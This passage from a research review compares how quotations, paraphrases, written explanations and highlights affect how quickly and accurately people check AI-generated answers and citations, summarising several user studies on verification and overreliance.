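Even a reviewer who doesn't care what caused a label has to check the explanation against the document, and this probably takes more work the further the model's wording departs from the document's. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured that work for cited answers to questions. Their results on checking should carry over to explanations of labels, because checking an explanation against a document is much like checking a sentence of an answer against its source, but their results on which answers people find useful may not.

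They place answers on a scale from the search engine, which shows snippets of web pages, to the chatbot that answers freely without citing anything. In their survey of 200 people, respondents preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from.

### The five formats

Worledge and colleagues define five formats by comparing each sentence of an answer, u, with the set of quotations it cites, Q. "Q ⇒ u" means u must be true if the quotations are, and "Q ⇔ u" means Q and u convey the same information.

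- Extractive: the answer is a list of passages copied from the sources, so each u is itself a quotation.
- Quoted: the answer joins word-for-word quotations, in quotation marks, with a few linking words (Q ⇔ u).
- Paraphrased: the answer rewords the quotations but conveys the same information (Q ⇔ u).
- Entailed: the answer may leave things out and draw conclusions, but it conveys no more information than the quotations (Q ⇒ u).
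- Abstractive: the answer may add claims that have no citation. Only the cited claims have to follow from the quotations.

The same scale applies to explanations of labels. For the Harwick footbridge, "The bridge was shut for part of 2019" would be an entailed explanation. The model's explanation was abstractive because "three months" went beyond the notice.

### Two film directors

One question in the study is whether the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* have directors from the same country. An extractive answer would list passages about the films and their directors, and the reader would have to find the relevant facts.

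The quoted answer gives those facts in four quotations. Two name the directors, Enrique Dawi and Reg Traviss, and the other two call Dawi "an Argentine film director" and Traviss "a British film director". A reader can easily check the quotations, but the answer doesn't include the conclusion, which is "no".

The paraphrased answer doesn't either, and it is no shorter. It also loses the directors' nationalities, which were the point of the question. It describes Dawi's contributions to Argentine cinema and Traviss's work in the British film industry, but people can work in a country's film industry without coming from that country. By the definition above, then, it isn't really a paraphrase.

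The entailed answer starts with "No" and explains in the same sentence that Dawi was Argentine and Traviss is British. It is the most useful of these answers, but it cites only three of the four quotations, omitting the one that gives Dawi's nationality. The quotation it cites about his film describes only the film as Argentine.

The advantage of abstractive answers is clearer with another question, which asks who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*. The quoted answer is that "she" had a recurring role and won an Emmy for it, which leaves out her name. The abstractive answer correctly names Elaine Stritch, but a reader has to look beyond the quoted words to confirm the name.

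### What the study measured

Worledge and colleagues compared seven systems on 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several sources, and consumer health questions. The extractive answers were lists of source passages, and GPT-4 wrote the quoted, paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources and Google's Vertex service added citations afterwards. The seventh was Google's Gemini chatbot, with the citations from its "Double-check response" button.

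Thirty-one crowdworkers who had passed a screening test judged the answers. The main measures were:

- Perceived utility: how useful the answer seems, from 1 to 3.
- Citation precision: the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence.
- Citation coverage: the share of sentences in which the cited sources support every claim.
- Time to verify: how long a person takes to decide whether the sources support the whole sentence, divided by the same person's average time for quoted answers.

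Suppose an answer states that the Harwick footbridge opened in 2016 and cost £2 million, and cites the council's notice. The citation is precise because the notice gives the opening date, but the sentence isn't covered because the notice doesn't mention the cost. If an annotator takes 30 seconds to check this sentence and averages 20 seconds on quoted sentences, the relative time to verify is 1.5.

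### More useful answers with less support

Perceived utility rose by as much as 200% from the extractive end of the scale to the abstractive end. Ratings ran from 1 to 3, so their average could rise by 200% only if every rating went from the minimum to the maximum. The researchers probably rescaled the ratings to start at zero, in which case a rise from 1.5 to 2.5 would count as 200%.

Quoted answers did better than the headline figure suggests. In the samples that Worledge and colleagues examined for failures, about 74% of quoted answers had the top rating for utility. When the quoted answer was rated lower, the entailed version got the top rating 89.6% of the time. The faults of the low-rated quoted answers varied with the type of question. When the question combined several facts, about half gave the premises without the conclusion. Of the low-rated answers meant for third-graders, 72%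 were in an unsuitable style, and of those about health, 80% were too long.

A missing conclusion matters less when the quotation explains a label, because the label is the conclusion. Writing "No" in front of the four quotations about the directors would have fixed that answer too.

The annotators often couldn't tell whether an answer was true, so perceived utility also doesn't measure correctness. In one answer, Gemini wrote that the director of *The Navigator* was born earlier than the director of another film, then gave their birth years as 1956 and 1937. A reader can catch that mistake without opening a source, but most mistakes are less obvious.

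Coverage fell by over 50% between the extractive answers and GPT-4's answers with citations added afterwards. It was 43.4% for the latter and 15.0% for Gemini. The counts in the paper's failure analysis, which give slightly different totals, show what was wrong with the other sentences. These are percentages of all sentences:

| System | Fully supported | No citation | Citation without full support |
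|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| Paraphrased | 89 | 3 | 8 |
| Entailed | 85 | 3 | 12 |
| Abstractive | 76 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 43 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemini | 17 | 70 | 13 |

Most of the drop in coverage comes from how the system finds its citations. Coverage fell by 14 points from the quoted format to the abstractive one. It fell by another 33 points when GPT-4 wrote the answer first and Vertex looked for sources afterward, although those answers are also abstractive.

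The last column matters most to a reviewer because a missing citation is obvious, while a sentence with a citation looks supported until someone reads the source. Only 3% of the sentences in quoted answers were misleading in this way, compared with 12% in entailed ones. Gemini's rate was 13%, close to the abstractive format's 14%. Its coverage was low mainly because most of its sentences had no citation. About 56% of its cited sentences were fully supported.

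### How long checking takes

Annotators took up to three times as long to check a sentence when its citations were added after it was written as they did to check a quoted one. Some of that time went on reading extra sources, since these sentences averaged 3.14 citations each, compared with 1.19 for quoted ones. But the number of citations can't explain the whole difference, because Gemini's cited sentences had only one citation each and still took longer to check than those in any of the formats built from quotations.

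The comparison between quoted and paraphrased answers is cleaner because both are supposed to convey the same information. Paraphrased answers had only slightly more citations (1.33 per sentence) but took over 40% longer to check. The annotator has to decide whether different wordings mean the same thing, as with "a British film director" and "known for his work in the British film industry". Checking times also rose as answers became more abstractive when Worledge and colleagues counted only fully supported sentences, so errors in the answers don't explain the pattern.

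The advantage of quoting depends on the fact that annotators were told to trust that every quotation was word for word. A real reviewer can trust a quotation only after a text search has confirmed it.

Annotators still had to check that a quotation kept its original meaning. One example in their training material includes the quotation "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production." In the source, "these uses" refers to products such as glass, grease and batteries, but in the answer the quotation follows a sentence about isolating lithium metal by electrolysis, so it seems to refer to electrolysis. In a sample of 1,383 citations in quoted answers, Worledge and colleagues found only three real precision errors, all quotations taken out of context.

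The figures for Gemini and for citations added afterwards are less certain than the rest because they come from a later round, about a month after the first, in which only 14 of the 31 annotators took part. Those 14 rechecked some quoted answers to provide a new baseline.

Quotations also save less checking time over a whole answer than over a single sentence. Entailed answers averaged 33 words and quoted ones 57, so readers had less to check in an entailed answer. In the noisier data for whole answers, entailed and abstractive answers took about as long to check as quoted ones, or longer. Paraphrased answers averaged 60 words and had no quotation marks to guide the reader.

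### Choosing quotations before writing

Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% in all the formats built from quotations, including the abstractive one. GPT-4 first assembled the quoted answer from the sources, then rewrote it in each of the other formats without seeing the sources again. To add citations, it only had to match each sentence to the few quotations it had started from.

Adding citations afterwards is harder because the system has to find a page that supports a claim it has already made, and a page on a similar subject can easily be mistaken for support. For example, GPT-4 wrote that plain English makes information easy for a wide audience to understand, and Vertex attached a page on the house style of the International Organization for Standardization. The page says that documents should be easy to understand, but it isn't about plain English. Shared keywords accounted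 for 68% of the precision errors examined for GPT-4 with Vertex and 75% of those for Gemini.

Some claims also need several sources at once. If one page names a man's mother and another names her father, only the two together show who his maternal grandfather was. A system that scores each page separately will reject both. Ten candidate pages can be combined in 1,023 ways, so testing every combination takes a lot of computation. Worledge and colleagues suggest splitting the sentence into smaller claims and finding a source for each.

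They took the idea of choosing quotations first from Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, who divide the work into three steps:

1. The model selects relevant passages from the documents.
2. It groups the passages, with one group for each sentence it plans to write.
3. It writes each sentence from its group of passages, taking account of the sentences before it.

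The passages in each group then serve as that sentence's citation. Slobodkin and colleagues compared a version of this method, which merges the last two steps, with a system that cites whole documents. Annotators checked the results:

| Task | Citation | Sentences fully supported (%) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 89.3 | 47 |
| Summaries | Passages chosen first | 79.9 | 22 |
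| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 87.6 | 59 |
| Answers to questions | Passages chosen first | 94.4 | 35 |

Checking was much faster in both tasks, but support for the summaries fell by 9 points. About 42% of the sentences counted as unsupported had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence or the next one. The model had access to the text around its chosen passages and had apparently used details from it. A reviewer could find many of these details by reading a little further.

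The time saved may have come from the shorter citations rather than the order of the steps. Citations averaged 48 tokens per answer sentence when passages were chosen first, compared with 2,153 when whole documents were cited, but a model can also look for short passages after writing its answer. *LAQuer* (2025) reports that prompting a model to find these passages worked much better than using the model's internal signals. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on clinical guidelines, a later search found much of the support that Claude Opus 5's quotations had left out. But Opus 5 had written its answers from those guidelines, whereas GPT-4 had answered from memory before Vertex looked for sources. Searching afterwards is more promising when the evidence is in a document the model has already read, as it is when a model labels a document.

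Choosing quotations first also has drawbacks. Worledge and colleagues generated each quoted answer ten times and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words, which would be too slow and expensive for most products. Their system also failed to answer 44 of 300 sampled questions that required a web search, mostly because the search found nothing useful. Gemini declined only 13 of those. When the sources came with the question, the quotation-based system answered all 300 sampled questions and Gemini declined 42.

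### Citations in newer systems

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but other systems also cite poorly. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early human audit of search engines that write answers, found that 74.5% of citations were accurate. Later audits cover deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public systems on 303 questions. As of August 2025, citation accuracy in the research modes ranged from about 50% for Gemini to 79.1% for GPT-5, while GPT-5's ordinary web search scored 31.4%. The judge was a language model whose verdicts agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 test cases). Some of the numbers also look doubtful. Gemini's accuracy is 40.3% in the paper's text but 50.3% in its table, and GPT-5's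 research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three separate measures.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models in their own research agent (*Cited but Not Verified*, May 2026). For the commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 76.8%, while GPT-5.4 reached 47.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.5%. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

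The scoring may have been too harsh. A citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, even if it was there to support only the last one. For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters. If they did the same when checking facts, they would have missed any support past that point.

Other benchmarks give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The methods differ too much for the figures to show whether citations have improved since 2024.

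Comparisons within a single benchmark are safer. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that a model with more material is more likely to confuse its sources. A model that labels a single document has fewer sources to confuse, though a long document could cause similar trouble. Neither they nor Venkit and colleagues report how long people took to check the citations, so it isn't clear whether checking has become quicker.

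## Finding wrong answers with passages, written explanations and highlights

Worledge and colleagues measured how long people took to check an answer against its sources, but not how many wrong answers they accepted. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, measured both. They studied a common use of language models, turning documents into a table with a row for each document and a column for each question. A person then has to check the cells.

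Their documents were three articles, each about conserving a threatened animal, from The Conversation, a website that publishes research news for general readers. The table had five columns: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, filled in all 15 cells correctly, so the researchers also prompted it for plausible wrong answers. They gave each participant a mix of answers, about 30% of them wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct location was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada.

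The participants were 162 American adults from a crowdsourcing platform. They marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and each of three groups of 54 had a different aid:

- The full article, as a searchable PDF.
- Three paragraphs from the article, chosen by BM25, a standard search formula that ranks text by how well its words match a query. The query consisted of the column heading and the answer.
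- A written explanation of the answer, generated by GPT-OSS-20B.

The groups with passages and explanations couldn't open the article.

### Faster checking, more missed errors

| | Full article | Passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Accuracy on right answers (%) | 91 | 84 | 98 |
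| Accuracy on wrong answers (%) | 74 | 81 | 41 |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If r is a group's accuracy on right answers and w its accuracy on wrong ones, then

overall accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3w

share accepted = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting one from the other gives w = (overall accuracy − share accepted + 0.3) / 0.6. For the group with explanations, that is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.41. The results are approximate because the share of wrong answers was 30% only on average.

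Passages and written explanations both saved time, but people with written explanations accepted about 59% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for people with the full article and 19% for people with passages. Passages cut checking time by more than a quarter and kept overall accuracy close to that of the full article. However, people with passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article. In a real project, someone would have to check those answers again.

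People with explanations didn't notice that they were missing more errors. Average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in every group. People with explanations also rated them no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the passages. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, although all the groups judged answers from the same set. Irons and colleagues suggest a possible cycle in which people accept more answers, conclude that the AI is accurate, and then check less carefully.

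### Why right and wrong answers need separate figures

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. If Irons and colleagues had reported no other measure of accuracy, written explanations would have seemed to cut checking time by nearly half with little or no loss of accuracy.

Overall accuracy also depends on what share of the answers are wrong. The next table varies that share while keeping each group's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers fixed. All figures are percentages.

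| Share of answers that are wrong | Full article | Passages | Written explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82 | 82 | 69 | 50 |
| 30 | 86 | 83 | 81 | 70 |
| 5 | 90 | 84 | 95 | 95 |

With 5% wrong answers, explanations appear to be the best aid, although people using them still miss about 59% of the errors and do no better overall than someone who accepts every answer without reading it. Real reviewers might behave differently when errors are rare, but whichever aid made people accept the most answers would still have an advantage. Palod and colleagues controlled the share of wrong answers in their experiment for this reason. They point out that when a model is nearly perfect, people who trust every answer are usually right, so every kind of explanation seems to work.

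The share of answers accepted can mislead too. A perfect reviewer would have accepted 70% of the answers, since 70% were right. The group with the full article came very close to that, partly because their mistakes cancelled out. They wrongly accepted about 8% of all the answers and wrongly rejected about 6%.

### Short answers and longer ones

Irons and colleagues also compared short answers (the location and the technology) with longer ones that summarised or listed several things. For short answers, the choice of aid made no significant difference to accuracy. For longer ones, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. The full-article group also did better than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

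The two aids seem to have failed in opposite ways on the longer answers. People with explanations accepted far more of them than the other groups, and people with passages accepted fewer than those with the full article. One sentence giving the true location is enough to reject "Alberta, Canada", but confirming a list of threats that includes pine martens, shifting spring weather and the loss of eggs and chicks may require several parts of the article, and three paragraphs might not cover them all. Irons and colleagues speculate that people tended to reject an answer when the passages weren't enough to confirm it.

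If so, the 81% accuracy on wrong answers overstates how well passages expose errors, because people rejected some of those answers for lack of support without seeing that they were false. Rejecting an unsupported answer is still reasonable for a reviewer who can ask for a second look. The comparison was exploratory and used only six short and nine longer questions, so it needs repeating with other documents.

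### A model told to defend the answer

GPT-OSS-20B wrote the explanations from the article and an answer, with a prompt to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Participants, however, were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The same model had produced the answers, and it was not asked to check them. Someone who believes that an independent checker has approved an answer has a good reason to accept it, so the instructions may account for part of the effect.

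Another feature of the design, however, made some errors easier to catch. The model sometimes ignored the prompt and explained why a wrong answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants who saw one only had to believe it. Participants overall probably caught fewer than 41% of the errors that the model did defend, but it isn't clear how many fewer without knowing how often the model objected.

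Apart from the instructions to participants, the set-up resembles ordinary use, since a model that explains its own label normally argues for it. The passages are less like the extractive explanations a model would give, because BM25 selects them by matching words, regardless of whether they support an answer, while a model that has misread a document may choose quotations that fit its mistake. The study is therefore good evidence for showing reviewers relevant source text, but weaker evidence for showing them quotations the model chose.

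The passages may also have worked better because the researchers had the model invent the wrong answers, so almost any relevant paragraph would contradict an answer like "Alberta, Canada". Many real errors instead come from misreading a sentence in the document, and a passage containing that sentence can seem to support the wrong answer.

The participants had no stake in the table and no special knowledge of the subject. Irons and colleagues expect professional data curators might be less willing to accept the explanations. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar pattern in claim checking, where showing evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

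Irons and colleagues connect their result to older research on automation, which found that people often benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become less attentive when it recommends a decision. The connection seems plausible, but their experiment can't test it because the explanations differed from the passages in two ways at once. They were in the model's own words, and they usually argued for a verdict. A cleaner test would change only one thing about the text.

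### Adding highlights to the same reasoning

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, used highlighted chain of thought to link a model's reasoning to the facts it uses. The model first repeats the question and puts numbered tags around the facts needed to answer it. It then writes out its reasoning and puts the matching tag around each mention of those facts. The reader sees the tags as coloured highlights. The result is an abstractive explanation with extractive links to the input.

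The researchers chose 120 answers, half of them wrong, to arithmetic word problems and questions about short passages. They made a second version of each answer by removing only the highlights. Sixty-three students judged ten answers each, with up to two minutes per answer. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
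| Seconds per answer | 47.26 | 62.38 |
| Accuracy on right answers (%) | 84.48 | 78.82 |
| Accuracy on wrong answers (%) | 54.83 | 72.21 |

People who saw highlights took almost a quarter less time and recognised more of the right answers. But they also accepted about 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for people who read the same reasoning without highlights.

The loss on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. With about 30 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the 5.7-point gain could easily be due to chance, while the 17.4-point loss is about two and a half standard errors from zero.

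Time-outs may also have affected the results, because Nguyen and colleagues recorded a judgement of "incorrect" when a student ran out of time. This counted as a mistake if the answer was right and as a success if it was wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. If nobody with highlights timed out, time-outs on 7% of the right answers in the other group would have been enough to produce the whole gain from highlights on right answers. Producing the whole loss on wrong answers would have required time-outs on about 38% of them, which seems too many.

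### What the highlights made believable

Some of the wrong answers that students accepted show how highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals the American football player Garrett Hartley kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentions kicks from 46 and 19 yards, and later a 37-yard kick that ended the game. The model didn't highlight the 37-yard kick and answered two instead of three. This is another case of the selective quotation problem. The whole passage was on the screen, but a reader who follows the colours has no particular reason to look at the unmarked sentence.

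In another case the highlights were correct. Arash has ¥90 towards a music festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The question is how much he still needs. The model worked out that the club would pay ¥84, but then subtracted only Arash's ¥90 from the cost and answered ¥330. The right answer is ¥246. Every highlighted number was in the question, so a reader who checked the highlights would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was the failure to subtract the ¥84, and a reader could have checked that step only if the model had written out its working.

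Letting the model repeat the question is also risky, because a reviewer who reads the copy instead of the original could miss most of the question. On a set of long puzzles about shuffled objects, the questions averaged 3,244 tokens, but the model's tagged copies averaged 608.

### Do highlights help overall?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall because models are usually right. They estimate a reviewer's accuracy as

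P = M × R + (1 − M) × W

where M is the model's accuracy, R is the reviewer's accuracy on right answers and W is the reviewer's accuracy on wrong ones. With the figures from their experiment, highlights give a higher P whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For most of their datasets it was, and the estimated average gain was 3.3 points.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 90% of them are right. These are the mistakes reviewers would make at the rates in the experiment:

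| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 140 | 191 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 28 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 82 | 78 |

The group with highlights has the higher overall accuracy, but anyone who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would score 90%, which is better than both groups. Overall accuracy is clearly the wrong measure here, because the review is meant to find the 100 wrong answers, and reviewers miss 17 more of them with highlights. Whether the time saved and the 51 fewer mistaken rejections make up for that depends on how much harm an undetected error would do. They probably wouldn't for a medical record, but they might for a homework helper.

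Highlighting also made the models themselves more accurate, by an average of 2 to 3 points across five models on most kinds of task. If it raised the model's accuracy from 90% to 92.5%, only 75 of the 1,000 answers would be wrong, but reviewers would still accept about 34 of them, compared with 28 without highlights. Having the model write the tags but hiding the colours from reviewers could keep the gain in accuracy without making wrong answers harder to spot.

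### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for "error verifiability", meaning whether an explanation helps a reader tell if an answer is right. The score gives wrong answers full weight because, when most answers are right, a reader who accepts everything will look accurate. It also has to avoid crediting an explanation when the reader could already judge the answer without it.

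They therefore have raters judge each answer twice, once from the question and answer alone and once with the explanation. The two judgements can come from different raters. The correctness of the answer and the judgement made without the explanation divide the answers into four groups:

- FP: wrong answers that the rater accepted without the explanation.
- TN: wrong answers that the rater rejected without it.
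- FN: right answers that the rater rejected without it.
- TP: right answers that the rater accepted without it.

For each group, v is the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the explanation. The final score is the average:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Here is an invented example with 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with the explanation | v |
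|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| TN | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| FN | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| TP | 70 | 70 | 1.0 |

Without explanations, the rater judges the 10 TN answers and the 70 TP answers correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. With explanations, accuracy rises to 86%, but the rater catches only 8 of the 20 wrong answers, down from 10. The v_bal score is 0.65, not far above the 0.5 that a rater would get by accepting every answer or tossing a coin.

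The scores for the four groups are worth reporting as well as their average, v_bal. Explanations that scored 0.65 in all four groups would have the same v_bal as these but would be much better at exposing errors.

### Which explanations score well

Zhu and colleagues scored explanations from seven models on maths and general knowledge questions. The raters were three inexpensive language models. These are some of the results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

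| Model | Accuracy (%) | v_bal | FP | TN | FN | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4 | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.764 | 0.893 | 0.963 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7 | 0.627 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 0.942 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9 | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.263 | 0.950 | 0.991 |

The explanations of right answers score about equally well for all four models, but the explanations of wrong answers do not. DeepSeek-V3's explanations led raters to reject only 7% of the wrong answers they had initially accepted. Of the wrong answers they had initially rejected, raters still rejected only 26% after reading the explanation.

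Zhu and colleagues conclude that models become more persuasive as they become more capable, without their errors becoming easier to detect. Alternatively, strong models may make mistakes mainly on hard questions, where any rater would struggle. Separating the answers by the first judgement only roughly controls for difficulty. With a test this easy, some of the strongest models' "wrong" answers could also be due to mistakes in the answer key. The trend also has exceptions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick got 90.3% right and had the highest v_bal of the seven models, at 0.833.

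The same doubt applies to the effect of training. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu 3.1 8B through preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer that judges prefer. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%, while its FP score dropped from 0.717 to 0.602. They suggest that the training made wrong explanations more fluent and harder to doubt. The drop may also reflect the remaining errors, which were fewer and probably harder.

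The choice of raters is another weakness. In a check with 19 students and 40 maths answers, the language models and the students agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.5). The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of only about four judgements.

In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues let the raters reason before judging an answer on its own, but not before judging one with an explanation. They chose this set-up because it matched the students best, although for judging with an explanation, kappa was only slightly higher without reasoning (0.501) than with it (0.488). In the 40-answer check, language models that reasoned in both cases did better with explanations (90.8%) than without them (85.0%). Some of the low scores may therefore be due to raters having no chance to reason first, and a human reviewer in a hurry may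 have the same problem.

### What raises the score

Better presentation didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in a more professional style, or in simpler language, without changing the content. On GSM8K all of these rewrites lowered v_bal, by up to 0.080, and elsewhere the effects were mixed. Adding expressions of doubt only to the explanations the model was least sure of did no better than adding them to all or none, and the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

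For maths, the method that worked was comparing several attempts at the same problem. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model finds where the attempts disagree and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. If other attempts at the festival problem had given ¥246, the model could have added a warning that the club's contribution might be missing from the final subtraction. Reflect-and-rephrase raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 for the three models tested.

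These gains are small compared with the variation in the scores. The unmodified version of Tulu 3.1 8B has three different GSM8K scores across the paper, ranging from 0.757 to 0.839. But every model improved on both maths tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The method was unreliable on general knowledge questions, and it lowered one score by 0.069. Attempts by the same model can agree on a false fact, and comparing them then does not expose the error.

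For those questions, Zhu and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each claim in the explanation, and inserted a visible note after any claim it judged false or couldn't verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086. This success is less surprising because the raters were partly reading the stronger model's verdict, and a system with access to that model could have used it to correct the answer.

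Both successful methods add information the original explanation lacked. A well-chosen quotation could do the same, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test quotations, and their questions had no source documents to quote.

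## Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

In the summer of 2023, well before the experiments on tables and highlights, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared source text with written explanations as aids to fact-checking. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling other people, and half of them were true. There were five groups of 16:

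- Unaided: people saw only the claim.
- Passages: people saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked as most relevant. The first was open and the others opened with a click.
- Explanation: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read the same ten paragraphs, then wrote a short paragraph saying whether the claim was true and why.
- Contrastive explanation: ChatGPT wrote one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false.
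- Passages and explanation: people saw both, and the explanation cited the passages.

Unaided, people were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, and people with explanations needed only 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 for people with passages. On those figures the explanation looks like the better aid. But ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims, and the results change when these are separated from the rest:

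| Aid | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Contrastive explanation | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Passages and explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |

When the explanation was wrong, people who saw only the explanation accepted its verdict about 65% of the time. Irons and colleagues later found the same pattern with a newer model. In the earlier study, which had 16 people per group, accuracy on these claims was 0.35 with explanations and 0.54 with passages, a gap of a little over two standard errors. Accuracy with no aid was 0.49, only about 1.7 standard errors higher than with explanations, so it is less certain that wrong explanations were worse than no aid.

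People shown passages also did poorly on the 44 claims ChatGPT got wrong, scoring little better than chance. Missing evidence explains only part of this, because the paper's figures imply that the ten paragraphs, about 1,900 words in total, contained every sentence needed for 32 of those claims. The claims that misled ChatGPT were probably harder for people too.

Readers who overruled a wrong explanation usually found clues in the explanation itself. One claim said, in mock verse, that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then wrote that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. About 41% of the correct judgements made despite a wrong explanation came from contradictions of this kind. A more consistent model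 would give readers fewer chances to notice mistakes this way.

### Arguments for both sides, and both aids together

Contrastive explanations were meant to stop people from simply adopting ChatGPT's verdict. They raised accuracy from 0.35 to 0.56 on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong (p = 0.009), but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 where it was right (p = 0.008). Because ChatGPT was usually right, the loss outweighed the gain. Weighting 0.56 and 0.73 by how often each case arose gives an overall accuracy of about 0.69, lower than with passages.

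One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia as ranking him third when it argued for the claim, and as ranking him fifth, which is correct, when it argued against it. A reader can't tell from the two paragraphs which one reports Wikipedia accurately, but a quoted sentence from the article would have settled the question.

The last group had both the passages and the explanation. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was 0.43, not significantly better than with the explanation alone (p = 0.15). It was also lower than with the passages alone, though that difference could be due to chance. The paper's introduction states that both remedies significantly reduced overreliance, but the test supports this only for contrastive explanations.

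People in this group didn't ignore the passages. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than people who had only passages, and those who overruled a wrong explanation mostly credited the passages. Still, more than half of the judgements followed the wrong explanation, so having the evidence on the same screen was apparently not enough to prevent these errors. In their comments, people who saw explanations said they found them convincing, especially when the explanations quoted the passages. This was true even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

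### Explanations that name their evidence

Researchers compared the two formats for fact-checking before ChatGPT existed. In *Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News*, Kazemi, Li and colleagues (2021) tested Biased TextRank, an algorithm that picks out relevant text without any training, against explanations written by GPT-2, an early language model. The extractive method showed the most promise on political and health news. It was also much faster, taking milliseconds where GPT-2 took about a minute on a graphics processor. Even so, they recommended prioritizing abstractive explanations in future work, based on the intuition that more readable explanations would improve how people take in the news. The results of Si and colleagues suggest that readability also has drawbacks.

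A written explanation can also be built around quotations. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of this kind on 208 crowdworkers. Each participant saw eight claims from DRUID, a dataset that pairs claims from professional fact-checking websites with documents from the web. Each claim came with a verdict from the medium-sized open model Qwen2.5-14B, a certainty score, and two boxes that every participant could click to see excerpts from the documents the model had used.

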